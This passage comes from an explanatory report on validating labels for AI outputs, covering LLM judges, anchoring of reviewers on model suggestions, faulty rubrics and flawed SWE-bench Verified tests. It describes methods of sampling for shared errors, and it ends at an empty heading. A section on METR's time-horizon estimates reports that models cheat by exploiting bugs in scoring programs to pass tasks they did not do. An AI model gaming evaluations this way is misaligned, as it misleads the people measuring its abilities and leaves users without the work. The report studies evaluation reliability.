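| Human labels used for the correction | Estimated share of notes merged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (the judge's own answers) | 25.5% | |
| The 58 pairs on which the coders agreed | 37.5% | 22.0–55.7% |
| Coder B, all 100 pairs | 52.2% | 39.1–60.9% |
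| Coder A, all 100 pairs | 63.0% | 53.3–69.0% |

The estimates vary so much because the judge rejected about 93% of all pairs. With that many rejections, even a small error rate among them adds many merges. Coder A called 25.0% of the rejected pairs redundant, and coder B called 13.3% redundant. Among the rejected pairs on which the coders agreed, they called 4.9% redundant.

The judge also looked better when the check was restricted to agreed pairs, with a kappa of 0.42 against the coders' shared labels but only 0.28 and 0.29 against each coder's full set. The 42 excluded pairs are presumably the hardest, and the judge still had to label pairs like those in the full set. Ikeda and Ishikawa acknowledge that their consensus estimate assumes the judge errs at the same rate on agreed and disputed pairs. Anyone who validates an LLM judge only on outputs where the human reviewers agreed makes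 the same assumption.

Having a third person rule on the 42 disputed pairs would have hidden this problem. The audit would have produced a single estimate, which might have been anywhere in the range, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that another adjudicator could move it by 20 percentage points. Ikeda and Ishikawa instead kept the judge's labels as their working definition and published the estimates from all three human references, which is more useful to anyone deciding how much weight to give the 25.5% figure.

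### Seeing a label before giving one

The reviewers in each of these pairs labelled without seeing each other's labels, although the second reviewer for *CUA-SWE* had read summaries of earlier results and some calibration examples. Many labelling teams instead give the second reviewer a file that a person or model has already filled in.

Schroeder and colleagues tested this with labels suggested by a model. Their main experiment used 200 quotes from conversations among New Yorkers about health and vaccines, so the texts came from people rather than AI. Crowdworkers chose from 20 themes for each quote. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme normally counted if at least three of them chose it. The F1 score in the last row runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the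 model's labels match the crowd's, penalising both missed and false themes.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4's labels, at least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap with GPT-4's labels, all five people | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the crowd's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose by 0.32 because the people who supplied the reference labels had seen its answers first. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 for the same reason. Overlap stayed at 81–87% whether or not the screen said that the suggestions came from AI.

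The suggestions did not save time either. Unaided crowdworkers spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote, and those with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, though part of the difference may come from an extra question they answered about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their work.

(The number of participants is uncertain. The preprint gives 410 annotators, while the abstract that Schroeder and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives 350. Both describe about 7,000 annotations.)

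In the beta-factor model, a visible suggestion is a common cause, so a wrong one can mislead all five people at once. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because nobody knew which themes were right. The unaided crowd applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to 4 of the 200 quotes, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4 may have suggested the theme too freely, but it may also have reminded people of a theme they had overlooked, which is easy to do when choosing from 20.

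That second possibility is the main argument for showing reviewers an earlier set of labels, and Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested it on translations, nearly all of them by machine. Professional translators marked each stretch of text that contained an error and gave it a category and a severity. In a second pass, a translator received a marked-up document and could delete, change or add marks. The marks came from the same translator, from a different one or from an automatic system, and the translators were not told which. The ranges below cover Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations, as percentages of the number of marks at the start:

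| Source of the earlier marks | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Different translator | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| Automatic system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

Translators found many more errors on a second reading even when they were checking their own work, so some of the benefit comes from a second look rather than a second person. The additions were larger when a different translator did the second reading, rising from 30% to 59% for Chinese to English but only from 41% to 55% for English to German.

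Riley and colleagues also tested whether the translators trusted the earlier marks too much. In one document for each language pair, they marked randomly chosen words as major errors, avoiding anything that three human annotators had marked. Translators left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in the Chinese-to-English document and 24.8% in the English-to-German one, although the researchers had expected them to keep almost none. A few translators account for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%. Ordinary false marks are probably harder to reject than marks on random words, because a colleague had some reason to make them, so translators may keep more of them.

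The researchers had no answer key for the real errors, so they compared two sides that had no translators in common and could not have copied from each other. In one such comparison of the marked text, the F1 score for Chinese to English rose from 0.31 after one pass on each side to 0.36 after two. For English to German, it rose from 0.32 to 0.39. The two sides also agreed more often on which of two translations was better.

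This is better evidence than agreement between a first reviewer and a second who has read the first one's labels, but it still measures only reliability. All the translators used the same error categories, and both sides could have become more consistent about marking something that isn't an error. Part of the increase in overlap may also come from the extra marks alone, since two people who each mark more of a page will overlap more often by chance. Even after two passes, most of the marked text differed between the two sides.

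### Coverage and independence

The two experiments seem to have opposite results. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers moved a long way towards the suggestions, while Riley and colleagues' translators deleted about a quarter of the automatic marks and added around twice as many as they had received. The difference in participants partly explains this, because professional translators have more reason to trust their own judgement, and Schroeder and colleagues note that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence.

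The tasks also differed. Unaided translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems had, so translators who received the automatic marks still had many errors to find. They ended up marking roughly as many errors as the unaided translators, in 2% to 12% less time. Their marks also generally matched the two-pass human marks better than a single unaided pass did.

The case for visible labels is strongest when reviewers have to search a long output for an unknown number of faults. One person will usually miss many of them. Kim and colleagues found that when two human referees reviewed the same paper, one raised only about 26% of the other's criticisms. A reviewer who can see what a colleague has already found can look for the rest, but some of the colleague's false alarms will remain.

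When every output gets a single label, such as pass or fail, the second reviewer can only confirm or change the first label. Seeing that label makes an independent judgement harder without improving coverage, so it should stay hidden. It should also stay hidden whenever the labels will be used to measure agreement or to score the model that suggested them, since Schroeder and colleagues' results show how much a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the model.

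For searches, it is still unclear whether a second pass over visible marks does better than combining the results of two separate searches. Both methods take two readings of each output. Riley and colleagues did not report that comparison, and the proofreading experiments suggest that separate readers do well on errors that depend on meaning. A team that wants both benefits can have each reviewer search alone, save both files, and then exchange them for a second pass. The team can then measure independent agreement from the saved files and get better coverage from the revised ones, but each output takes four readings instead of two.

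## Errors that come from the rubric

The worked example assumed a rubric that mislabels 60 of 1,000 outputs, and its two careful reviewers agreed on nearly all of those 60. To find out how a faulty rubric affects real reviewers, researchers have to change the rubric while keeping the outputs and the reviewers the same.

### Same reviewers, different rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. The benchmark contains 1,147 comparisons, each with an instruction to a chatbot and two responses, and a judge must pick the better response. For each instruction, people who had not seen the responses wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions. Two annotators separately judged 100 randomly chosen comparisons, both with the human-written rubrics and with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Gemini also judged 100 comparisons with both sets of rubrics.

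| Judge | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. Switching from human-written to Gemini-written rubrics lowered the annotators' score by 31 percentage points and Gemini's by 29. Replacing the annotators with Gemini lowered the score by only 9 points under the human-written rubrics and 7 under the Gemini-written ones, so the choice of rubric mattered much more than the choice of judge.

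Zhang and colleagues took the comparisons from existing benchmarks and used the benchmark raters' preferences as the reference labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those raters. If the raters sometimes preferred the worse response, an annotator who chose the better one would be marked wrong. This makes the 92% a little uncertain, but it affects the gap between the columns less because both use the same reference labels.

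The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary audit. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult comparisons, and in many of them the worse response was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. A poor rubric does more harm when the wrong answer looks attractive. An audit team would also presumably edit a model's draft before using it.

In one example, the choice of rubric reverses the verdict. A user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. One response requests the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates an answer. The first response wins under the human-written rubric, which has reviewers check whether a response identifies the missing information and requests it. With the model-written rubric, reviewers check the arithmetic instead, so the second response wins. Two reviewers who applied the model-written rubric carefully would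 both choose the response with the invented interest rate.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their two annotators agreed, so nobody can tell how many of the wrong labels would have shown up as disagreements. If each annotator was wrong on 39 of the 100 comparisons, they could have shared anywhere from 0 to 39 errors, with about 15 expected if their errors were independent. With the human-written rubrics, they could have shared at most 8 errors.

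Drawing more rubrics from the same source did not help. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of model-written rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy as a judge fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Adding human-written criteria did help, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. The likely reason is that the model-written rubrics left out important criteria, since the five methods they tested recovered only 26% to 54% of the human ones. Another rubric from the same model would then probably have the same gaps, as would a second reviewer who shared the first one's blind spot.

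### Groups that agree with themselves

People who write their own rubrics can also end up measuring different things. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, studied this with chatbots of the GPT-3 generation. Twelve of the researchers formed six pairs, and each pair acted as a separate research group. All six received the same short definitions of three qualities: how appropriate, informative and humanlike a chatbot's reply was. Each pair then developed its own guidelines for scoring replies from 1 to 5.

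Lee and colleagues designed a procedure for this, called LEAP:

1. The two researchers label the same 50 replies separately.
2. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each quality and take the average.
3. If the average is below 0.7, they discuss their disagreements for up to 30 minutes on a recorded video call, then label the same 50 replies again in a different order.
4. Once they reach 0.7, they move on to 50 new replies.
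5. After at least two rounds, they label 400 more replies and write guidelines for other people to use.

Groups 1 and 2 followed the full procedure and reached 0.7 agreement. Groups 3 to 6 used a version without the repeat labelling in step 3, and none reached 0.7. The high agreement in the first two groups therefore came partly from relabelling replies that the researchers had just discussed. Agreement in both groups fell when they moved on to new replies, although they then needed fewer repeats to restore it.

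Groups 1 and 2 never communicated, and their guidelines differed. Group 1 judged information content by how specific the reply was, while Group 2 judged it by the reply's length and factual accuracy. Annotators agreed less across groups than within them on all three qualities. The difference was smallest for appropriateness, which every group took to mean roughly whether the reply made sense in the conversation.

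The other four groups interpreted humanlikeness in two ways. Groups 3 and 6 looked only at the reply, so they could give a high score to a chatbot that just repeated a line from earlier in the conversation. Groups 4 and 5 read the whole conversation and gave it a low score. A research group that had only one of these pairs would have had no sign that the other interpretation existed.

Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to crowdworkers. The table shows how well the workers agreed when they used the guidelines from Groups 1 and 2:

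| | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used Group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used Group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The different guidelines had their clearest effect on the humanlikeness scores. For information content, workers who shared Group 1's guidelines agreed with each other less than they did with Group 2's workers, so the different guidelines can't be the main problem there. All of these workers had passed a pilot in which they reached an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers. The written guidelines apparently left out much of what each pair had settled in conversation.

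The study has no correct scores, so it can't show whether either group was wrong. It does show that two people can agree closely on a definition that another competent pair would not use.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar and colleagues (2023) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks whose test items were written by crowdworkers, and found a related problem with the examples in the instructions. The workers tended to imitate patterns in those examples, so the patterns were too common in the finished benchmarks and made models look better than they were. Writing test items is a different job from labelling outputs, so the result applies only loosely here, but rubrics for AI outputs often include examples too. If every example of dangerous advice concerns medicines, both reviewers may be slower to notice dangerous advice about wiring.

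Lee's groups started from shared definitions, but in more recent work people have written whole rubrics from scratch. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school case studies. An LLM judge scored each answer against a checklist derived from the instructor's solution. To check this method, three annotators who had graded in business schools each wrote their own rubric for the same ten questions, then used it to grade the same ten answers. They had the case and the instructor's solution, and they wrote their rubrics before seeing the model's answers.

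The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two annotators' rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. The difference in length doesn't show how much the content differed, because two rubrics with eleven criteria each could cover quite different points, and one with eight could cover the same points as one with twelve by combining some of them.

Two annotators' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time. Ten points is roughly the value of one criterion on a rubric of this length. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

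Because each annotator graded with their own rubric, these differences combine disagreement about what to look for with disagreement about whether the answer had it. Patel and colleagues could have separated the two by having annotators grade with each other's rubrics. Most audit teams would have chosen one of the three rubrics and given it to everybody. Much of the variation in scores would then have disappeared, even if the chosen rubric wasn't the best one.

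When the annotators compared their own rubrics with the automatically generated ones, they considered all but one pair either closely aligned or different but still valid. They also rated every automatically generated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable. Yet scores could differ widely between graders, so reading a rubric and finding it reasonable is weak evidence that it will produce the right labels.

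### Ambiguous rules and wrong rules

Whether a faulty rubric makes reviewers disagree depends on the fault. A rubric for AI-generated pictures of guide canes can illustrate this. Blind people hold these canes diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK and turned their views into seven criteria. For example, the cane must have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not have a curved handle or "decorative striped patterns (candy canes)". A picture passes only if it meets all seven criteria.

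Suppose a picture shows a white cane with bands of red reflective tape. One reviewer might fail it for having a striped pattern. Another might pass it because the tape has a practical purpose and looks nothing like a candy cane. This disagreement over an ambiguous criterion would go to an adjudicator, who could ask for clearer wording. Workshop participants also disagreed about red tape, and the researchers left it out of the rubric.

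For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing notes in braille, requires the picture to "include a display for visual feedback". Braille notetakers don't typically have a screen, and a blind user couldn't use one. The criterion is still clear, because anybody can see whether the picture shows a screen. Two reviewers would therefore both fail an accurate picture, and their matching labels would go straight into the final file.

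Ambiguous wording can also escape notice. Suppose a clause has one right reading and one wrong reading, and each reviewer chooses one and uses it for the whole batch. This is what would happen with 100 pairs of reviewers who chose independently:

| Reviewers who choose the wrong reading | Pairs that disagree | Pairs that share the wrong reading | Pairs that share the right reading |
|---|---|---|---|
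| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 42 | 49 | 9 |
| 90% | 18 | 81 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Even when reviewers are evenly split between two readings of a rubric clause, half of the pairs will agree on what it means. If 90% of reviewers misread the clause, the wording is clearly worse, but only 18% of pairs will disagree. A clause that nearly everyone misreads is also hard to tell apart from one that is clear but wrong. Most audits have only one pair of reviewers, so a lack of disagreement over a clause doesn't show that the clause is clear.

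A gap in the rubric may or may not make reviewers disagree. In one RubricBench comparison, both responses gave hydration advice that met every criterion, and the rubric had no rule for breaking a tie. The LLM judge made up an extra criterion to choose between them. Two people in that position might make up different criteria and disagree. But if the form doesn't force a choice, as with the server restarts in the earlier example, both reviewers record nothing.

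Dropping the criteria that people argue about raises agreement without necessarily making the labels better. Zhang and colleagues kept only criteria that had consensus, and the cane rubric leaves out red tape as well as highly contested features. To check how the finished rubrics affected the labels, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues had a researcher apply the rubrics to the workshop pictures. The labels matched the participants' majority view for over 80% of the pictures.

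If the majority view is the standard, the labels were wrong for up to a fifth of the pictures. Some of these may be the researcher's mistakes in applying the rubrics. But the researchers had based the rubrics on discussions of the same pictures, so the labels would probably match the majority view less often on new ones. The participants disagreed with each other on 33% of the pictures, so no rubric that gives each picture a single label could satisfy every participant.

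A rule that works in one place can also be wrong in another. The researchers point out that workshops in Tanzania, for example, might have produced different criteria for a guide cane. Two reviewers who applied the British rubric to pictures meant for Tanzania could agree just as often as they would on pictures meant for Britain.

### An AI system as the second reviewer

Replacing one of the two reviewers with an AI system could reduce the mistakes they share, because it wouldn't get bored halfway through the batch and might misread different outputs. But it would normally use the same rubric, so it could still share the errors that the rubric causes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Gemini's accuracy fell almost as much as the annotators' did when the rubric got worse. This suggests that the worse rubric led both to make errors, although the accuracy figures don't show whether those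 errors were on the same comparisons.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether AI judges with different designs make different mistakes. They compared three LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model gives only a probability for each permitted answer, which also shows its confidence, and doesn't write out its reasoning. All five judges received the same criteria for 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks that already had human labels.

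Rao and Callison-Burch divided the material into nine panels, seven of which used graded scales such as 1 to 5. From each of those seven, they took Jev's 12 most confident wrong judgements, 84 in all. With three LLM judges, that gave 252 chances to repeat one of Jev's errors. They then did the same for the Decider.

Some of these repeats would happen even if the judges' errors were unrelated. For example, if every judge is reluctant to give top marks, they will often give a good essay the same low mark. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore calculated a baseline from how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer to other outputs that were judged on the same criterion and had the same human label.

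| Decision model | Confident errors repeated by the LLM judges | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

Using a more expensive model or more reasoning made little difference. The LLM judges repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors when Rao and Callison-Burch used more expensive models from the same companies, and 97.2% when they increased the original models' reasoning. Combining several judges into a jury never significantly improved on the most accurate single judge.

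Other judges were most likely to repeat Jev's confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges' repeat rate exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven panels and by 9 points on the other. Some of the confident errors may also reflect disputable human labels. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors involved items the raters had disagreed on. Disagreement can't explain the repeated errors among the other 10, where the raters were unanimous.

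The judges' shared errors may come partly from the rubric. On six of the seven panels, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The gap was widest on a set of essays by English learners. Human raters put 36.3% of the scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the LLM judges each put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. In that case, systems from four companies would have made the same mistake because they were all given the same incomplete instructions.

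Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and the Decider's results don't fit it well. The Decider had read the same criteria, but in one setting it matched the human labels on 51.0% of the essay scores, almost the same as the 51.4% a human rater achieved against the other raters. They propose giving the criteria to people with no training in scoring these essays. If these people also gave low scores, the text of the criteria would be the likely cause; otherwise, the AI judges' training would be a better explanation.

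The study doesn't show how well a person and an AI system would do as a pair, because the human labels served as the answer key. The study counted the AI judge as wrong only when it disagreed with the human raters. If a faulty rule had led both to the same wrong label, the study would have counted the AI judge's answer as correct.

An AI reviewer can still help expose a problem with the rubric if it reads a clause differently from its human partner, as the LLM judge did in Lim and Neo's audit of coding agents. Their rule was sound, but if it had been flawed, the disagreement would have given them the same chance to notice. Two human reviewers who both ignored edits to comments would not have disagreed, so Lim and Neo would have had no reason to check the rule.

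The drawback is that many disagreements will have nothing to do with the rubric. On new pictures of the six objects in Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and a human annotator reached the same overall verdict 78% to 88% of the time, but on about one criterion in ten they agreed less than half the time. GPT-4o did badly on several criteria about shape and arrangement, such as whether the braille dots formed valid characters. The human annotator rejected all 50 pictures of a racing boat from Kerala, while GPT-4o accepted 17%. A team would have to work through many ordinary AI mistakes like these to find the few disagreements that reveal a bad rule.

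Letting the AI system write the rubric as well is probably the worst arrangement. In RubricBench, seven models judged with 47% to 60% accuracy using rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% using human-written ones. If a model fails to account for a braille notetaker having no screen, it is unlikely to flag a criterion that requires one.

### Tests that several reviewers approved

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model changes the code to fix a problem, and automated tests, in effect the rubric, determine whether the fix works. Several people checked these tests. If a correct solution fails a test, it will fail every time, and having two people record the result would not catch the error.

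*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI used human reviewers to remove such tests before releasing the benchmark. Three software developers separately reviewed each candidate problem under the same instructions and rated from 0 to 3 how seriously its tests risked rejecting valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe rating and dropped the problem if it was 2 or 3. One reviewer could therefore exclude a problem, much as one reader could have a woman recalled under the original Dutch mammogram rule.

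Many flawed tests got through anyway. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026, covering 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen these problems because models often failed them, and flawed tests are one reason models fail, so the proportion is probably much lower among the other 362. Even if all of those are sound, about 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

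The developers labelled test items rather than AI outputs, but their mistakes had the same effect as a faulty rubric, because every later model had to pass the tests they approved. A flawed problem could survive only if all three developers rated its tests 0 or 1. It is less clear whether OpenAI's instructions to the developers were at fault, since they explicitly covered tests that reject valid solutions.

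The cut-off between ratings of 1 and 2 may explain some of the failures. A rating of 1 meant the tests would accept most correct solutions but might reject some unusual ones, and OpenAI kept problems with that rating. If the developers correctly gave a test a 1 and the auditors later counted it as flawed, the instructions caused the failure.

The instructions called for a score of at least 2 if a test rejected a reasonable solution, but all three developers made the same interpretation error. This error would be easy to make, because a reviewer has to think of a correct solution that the test's author did not expect. The auditors had an easier starting point because they already knew which problems models kept failing.

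The 59.4% figure doesn't separate these two causes. Separating them would require comparing the original ratings with the audit, problem by problem. Several 1s for the same flawed problem would point towards the cut-off, while three 0s would suggest that the developers had missed the flaw.

### When one rule decides the result

A scoring rule can also change a result greatly without anyone making a mistake. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Models sometimes cheat in these tests by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program.

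In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Two reviewers could agree on every case of cheating and record their verdicts correctly, and the estimate would still depend on how the rubric scores cheating.

The gap is so large partly because of how METR calculates the time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the rate drops to 50%. If cheating turns enough failures on long tasks into successes, that length may be well beyond the longest tasks in the test, which makes the estimate an extrapolation. METR had already warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it does not consider either figure for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

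If the goal is to measure how much useful work the model can do, cheating should count as failure, because the user doesn't get the work. But that rule could underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Clearer wording can't settle this, because it is what Tai and Li would call a decision about what to measure. METR published both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on that decision. If it had published only one, readers couldn't have worked out the other, even if the reviewers had agreed perfectly.

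## Audit designs that can find a rubric error

An adjudicator who sees only disagreements will find very few rubric errors, even though teams that label in pairs usually rely on one to catch mistakes. When a rule is clear but wrong, both reviewers apply it and agree. In the worked example with 1,000 outputs, about 56 of the 905 agreed labels were wrong, and the adjudicator saw none of them.

In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical answers, annotators and an LLM judge both look for possible errors, and an adjudicator decides which are real. Using both should bring more errors to the adjudicator, but any error that the annotators and the LLM judge all miss will still get through.

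Disagreements are more useful for finding ambiguous rules. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, suggest calculating agreement separately for each question in a rubric. In their synthetic data, three reviewers had a kappa of 0.65 on one question and 0.09 on another, so the wording of the second question needs attention. But a team needs information from outside the rubric to find a rule that everybody applies in the same wrong way.

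### Checking a random sample of agreed labels

The simplest remedy is to draw some of the agreed labels at random and have somebody judge those outputs again. About 6.2% of the agreed labels in the worked example are wrong, so a sample of 100 will contain about six of them on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.062)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

These 100 extra judgements are therefore almost certain to include an error that 1,000 second labels failed to expose.

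Six wrong labels in a sample of 100 give only a rough estimate of how many of the 905 agreed labels are wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 12%, or roughly 25 to 113 labels. But six outputs are often enough to see whether one clause caused most of the errors.

A clean sample is less reassuring than it looks. If n sampled labels are all correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of u for which (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. For 60 labels,

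u = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

or about 5%, which would still allow 44 wrong labels among the 905. A quick approximation is 3/n, so getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 correct labels, or slightly fewer when the sample is a large part of the batch.

In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers seldom justify their sample sizes and often choose small ones. They propose acceptance sampling, in which a team decides whether to accept a batch instead of estimating its error rate. This can halve the sample needed. It suits a team that is buying labels, but is less useful for repairing a rubric, which also requires finding out what the errors have in common.

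Random samples can miss rare problems. If a faulty rubric clause affects only 10 of the 905 agreed labels, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about 31% of the time. The team can reduce this risk by sampling rare verdicts more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, shows how the weighting works. The researchers drew 90 of 1,400 tasks with agreed labels, taking more from the categories that recorded a fault in the task. Reviewers judged the 90 without seeing the existing labels, and the researchers ended up changing two. Both were in a category with 149 of the 1,400 tasks, from which the sample included 25, so the estimated error rate is

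(149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) ≈ 0.85%

or about 12 wrong labels. The researchers don't treat this as an upper bound, because categories with no errors in the sample may still contain some. Both corrections concerned misjudgements of the material, so here the sample exposed interpretation errors and not a faulty rule.

The checker shouldn't see the existing label. For *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product information from online shops, an expert checked 400 labels on which an AI pipeline agreed with the majority of a panel of language models. The expert could see the majority's label and overturned 12 of the 400, but none of the 100 on which the panel was unanimous. Unanimous labels may be more accurate, but finding no errors in 100 labels is also consistent with an error rate of about 3%. Seeing the labels may also have influenced the expert, since Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers moved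 a long way towards labels they had seen.

The sampling figures above also assume that the checker doesn't rely on the faulty rubric. A checker who applies it will approve the same wrong labels and report no errors. If the checker recognises only half of the wrong labels, a sample of 100 will reveal about three on average, and about 4% of the time it will reveal none. If such a checker finds no errors in 60 labels, the upper limit on the error rate is still about 10%.

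### A reader without the rubric

The checker should therefore receive the outputs and a short statement of what the labels are for, but not the rubric. If every edited file counts as overreach under the rubric but the team cares only about changes to how a program behaves, the checker would probably accept a corrected typo in a comment. The team could then compare the checker's verdict and the rubric-based label with the stated purpose.

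A reader without detailed rules will also make mistakes. If this reader misjudges 10% of outputs, a sample of 100 agreed labels will produce about 15 disputes. Only five or six of these will involve a wrong label, but someone has to examine all 15. Rubric errors should stand out somewhat because they repeat. For example, five disputes about edited comments suggest a problem with one clause of the rubric.

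This check fails when the reader shares the team's mistaken assumptions. A sighted reader might accept a rule that a braille notetaker must have a screen, but a blind person who uses a notetaker would object. The best reader is often someone who would use the outputs or be affected by them.

AI models can do a cheaper version of this check on the whole batch. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies it to 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 of them, every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, which differed from the reference answer. Those questions are sensible to check first, but some of their reference answers may be right, because models can make the same mistake. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% expected by chance. Human readers still need to check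 a random sample of the labels that the models didn't dispute.

### Two rubrics for one purpose

Two people can also write separate rubrics from the same statement of purpose. Two reviewers then apply both rubrics to the same outputs, and any output that passes one rubric but fails the other shows where the rules conflict. Each reviewer needs to use both rubrics, which the annotators in the business-school benchmark didn't do.

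The people who write a rubric shouldn't test it, because they can fill its gaps from memory. Tai and Li describe a codebook for statements about European summits whose trained coders reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Independent coders who had only its published text reached about 0.43.

With 50 outputs, two rubrics and two reviewers, this design takes 200 judgements plus the time to write a second rubric. The best time to run it is before the main labelling starts, because changing a rule then doesn't mean redoing any labels.

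Both writers may leave out the same point, as Knight and Leveson's programmers sometimes did. If the statement of purpose is wrong, two faithful rubrics will both be wrong, so somebody who will use the results should approve the statement first.

### Known answers and planted faults

Sometimes a test or a later event shows which label is correct. The team can run a program to check whether a coding agent's repair works, and a biopsy result may show whether a chatbot correctly identified a skin cancer. The team can mix outputs like these into the batch without marking them. If two careful reviewers both mislabel one and cite the same rubric clause, that clause is suspect.

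The team needs a fair number of outputs with known answers. If the rubric mislabels 6% of outputs, a sample of 20 will include no mislabelled outputs about 29% of the time, and a sample of 50 will include none about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the outputs with known answers resemble the rest of the batch, which they may not. A test can also measure the wrong thing or be faulty, as many were in SWE-bench Verified. Running a program shows whether a repair works, but not whether the agent had permission to make it.

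When no outcome exists, the team can create a known answer by planting a fault in a sound output. If the rubric forbids editing files, a planted edit mainly tests whether the reviewers are paying attention. To test the rubric itself, the team has to plant a fault that defeats the rubric's purpose but that the rubric doesn't mention, such as an agent restarting a live server. If both reviewers pass the output, the rubric probably has a gap. The team can also test for rules that are too strict by including a good output that the rubric might reject.

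Planting faults takes time, and somebody has to keep a list of the altered outputs and remove them before calculating results. The main weakness is that people can plant only the faults they think of, so somebody who didn't write the rubric should choose at least some of them, preferably from real complaints or past incidents.

### Letting reviewers object

Reviewers may suspect that a rule is wrong and apply it anyway because the form has no place to say so. Adding a "rubric does not fit" box solves this with little extra work. The reviewer still enters the label the rubric requires, then ticks the box and writes a sentence explaining the problem. If ticking the box replaced the label, reviewers could use it to avoid difficult decisions, and hard outputs would drop out of the results.

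The reason matters because different faults need different repairs. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a scanned-document collection, annotators recorded whether each document met the criteria for its assigned category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure", along with a sample of "yes" answers, partly to find criteria that needed revision. Some documents belonged in another category, so a new label would correct them. Others fitted several categories or none, and no single label could fix that.

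Even rare objections can expose a rubric error that affects many outputs. In the worked example, the rubric mislabels 60 outputs. If two reviewers each objected independently to 5% of them, about six would have at least one objection. In practice, a reviewer who finds a clause reasonable on one output will usually find it reasonable on the next. There may be no objections at all, so a column of empty objection boxes is weak evidence that the rubric is sound.

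### Two audits from 2026

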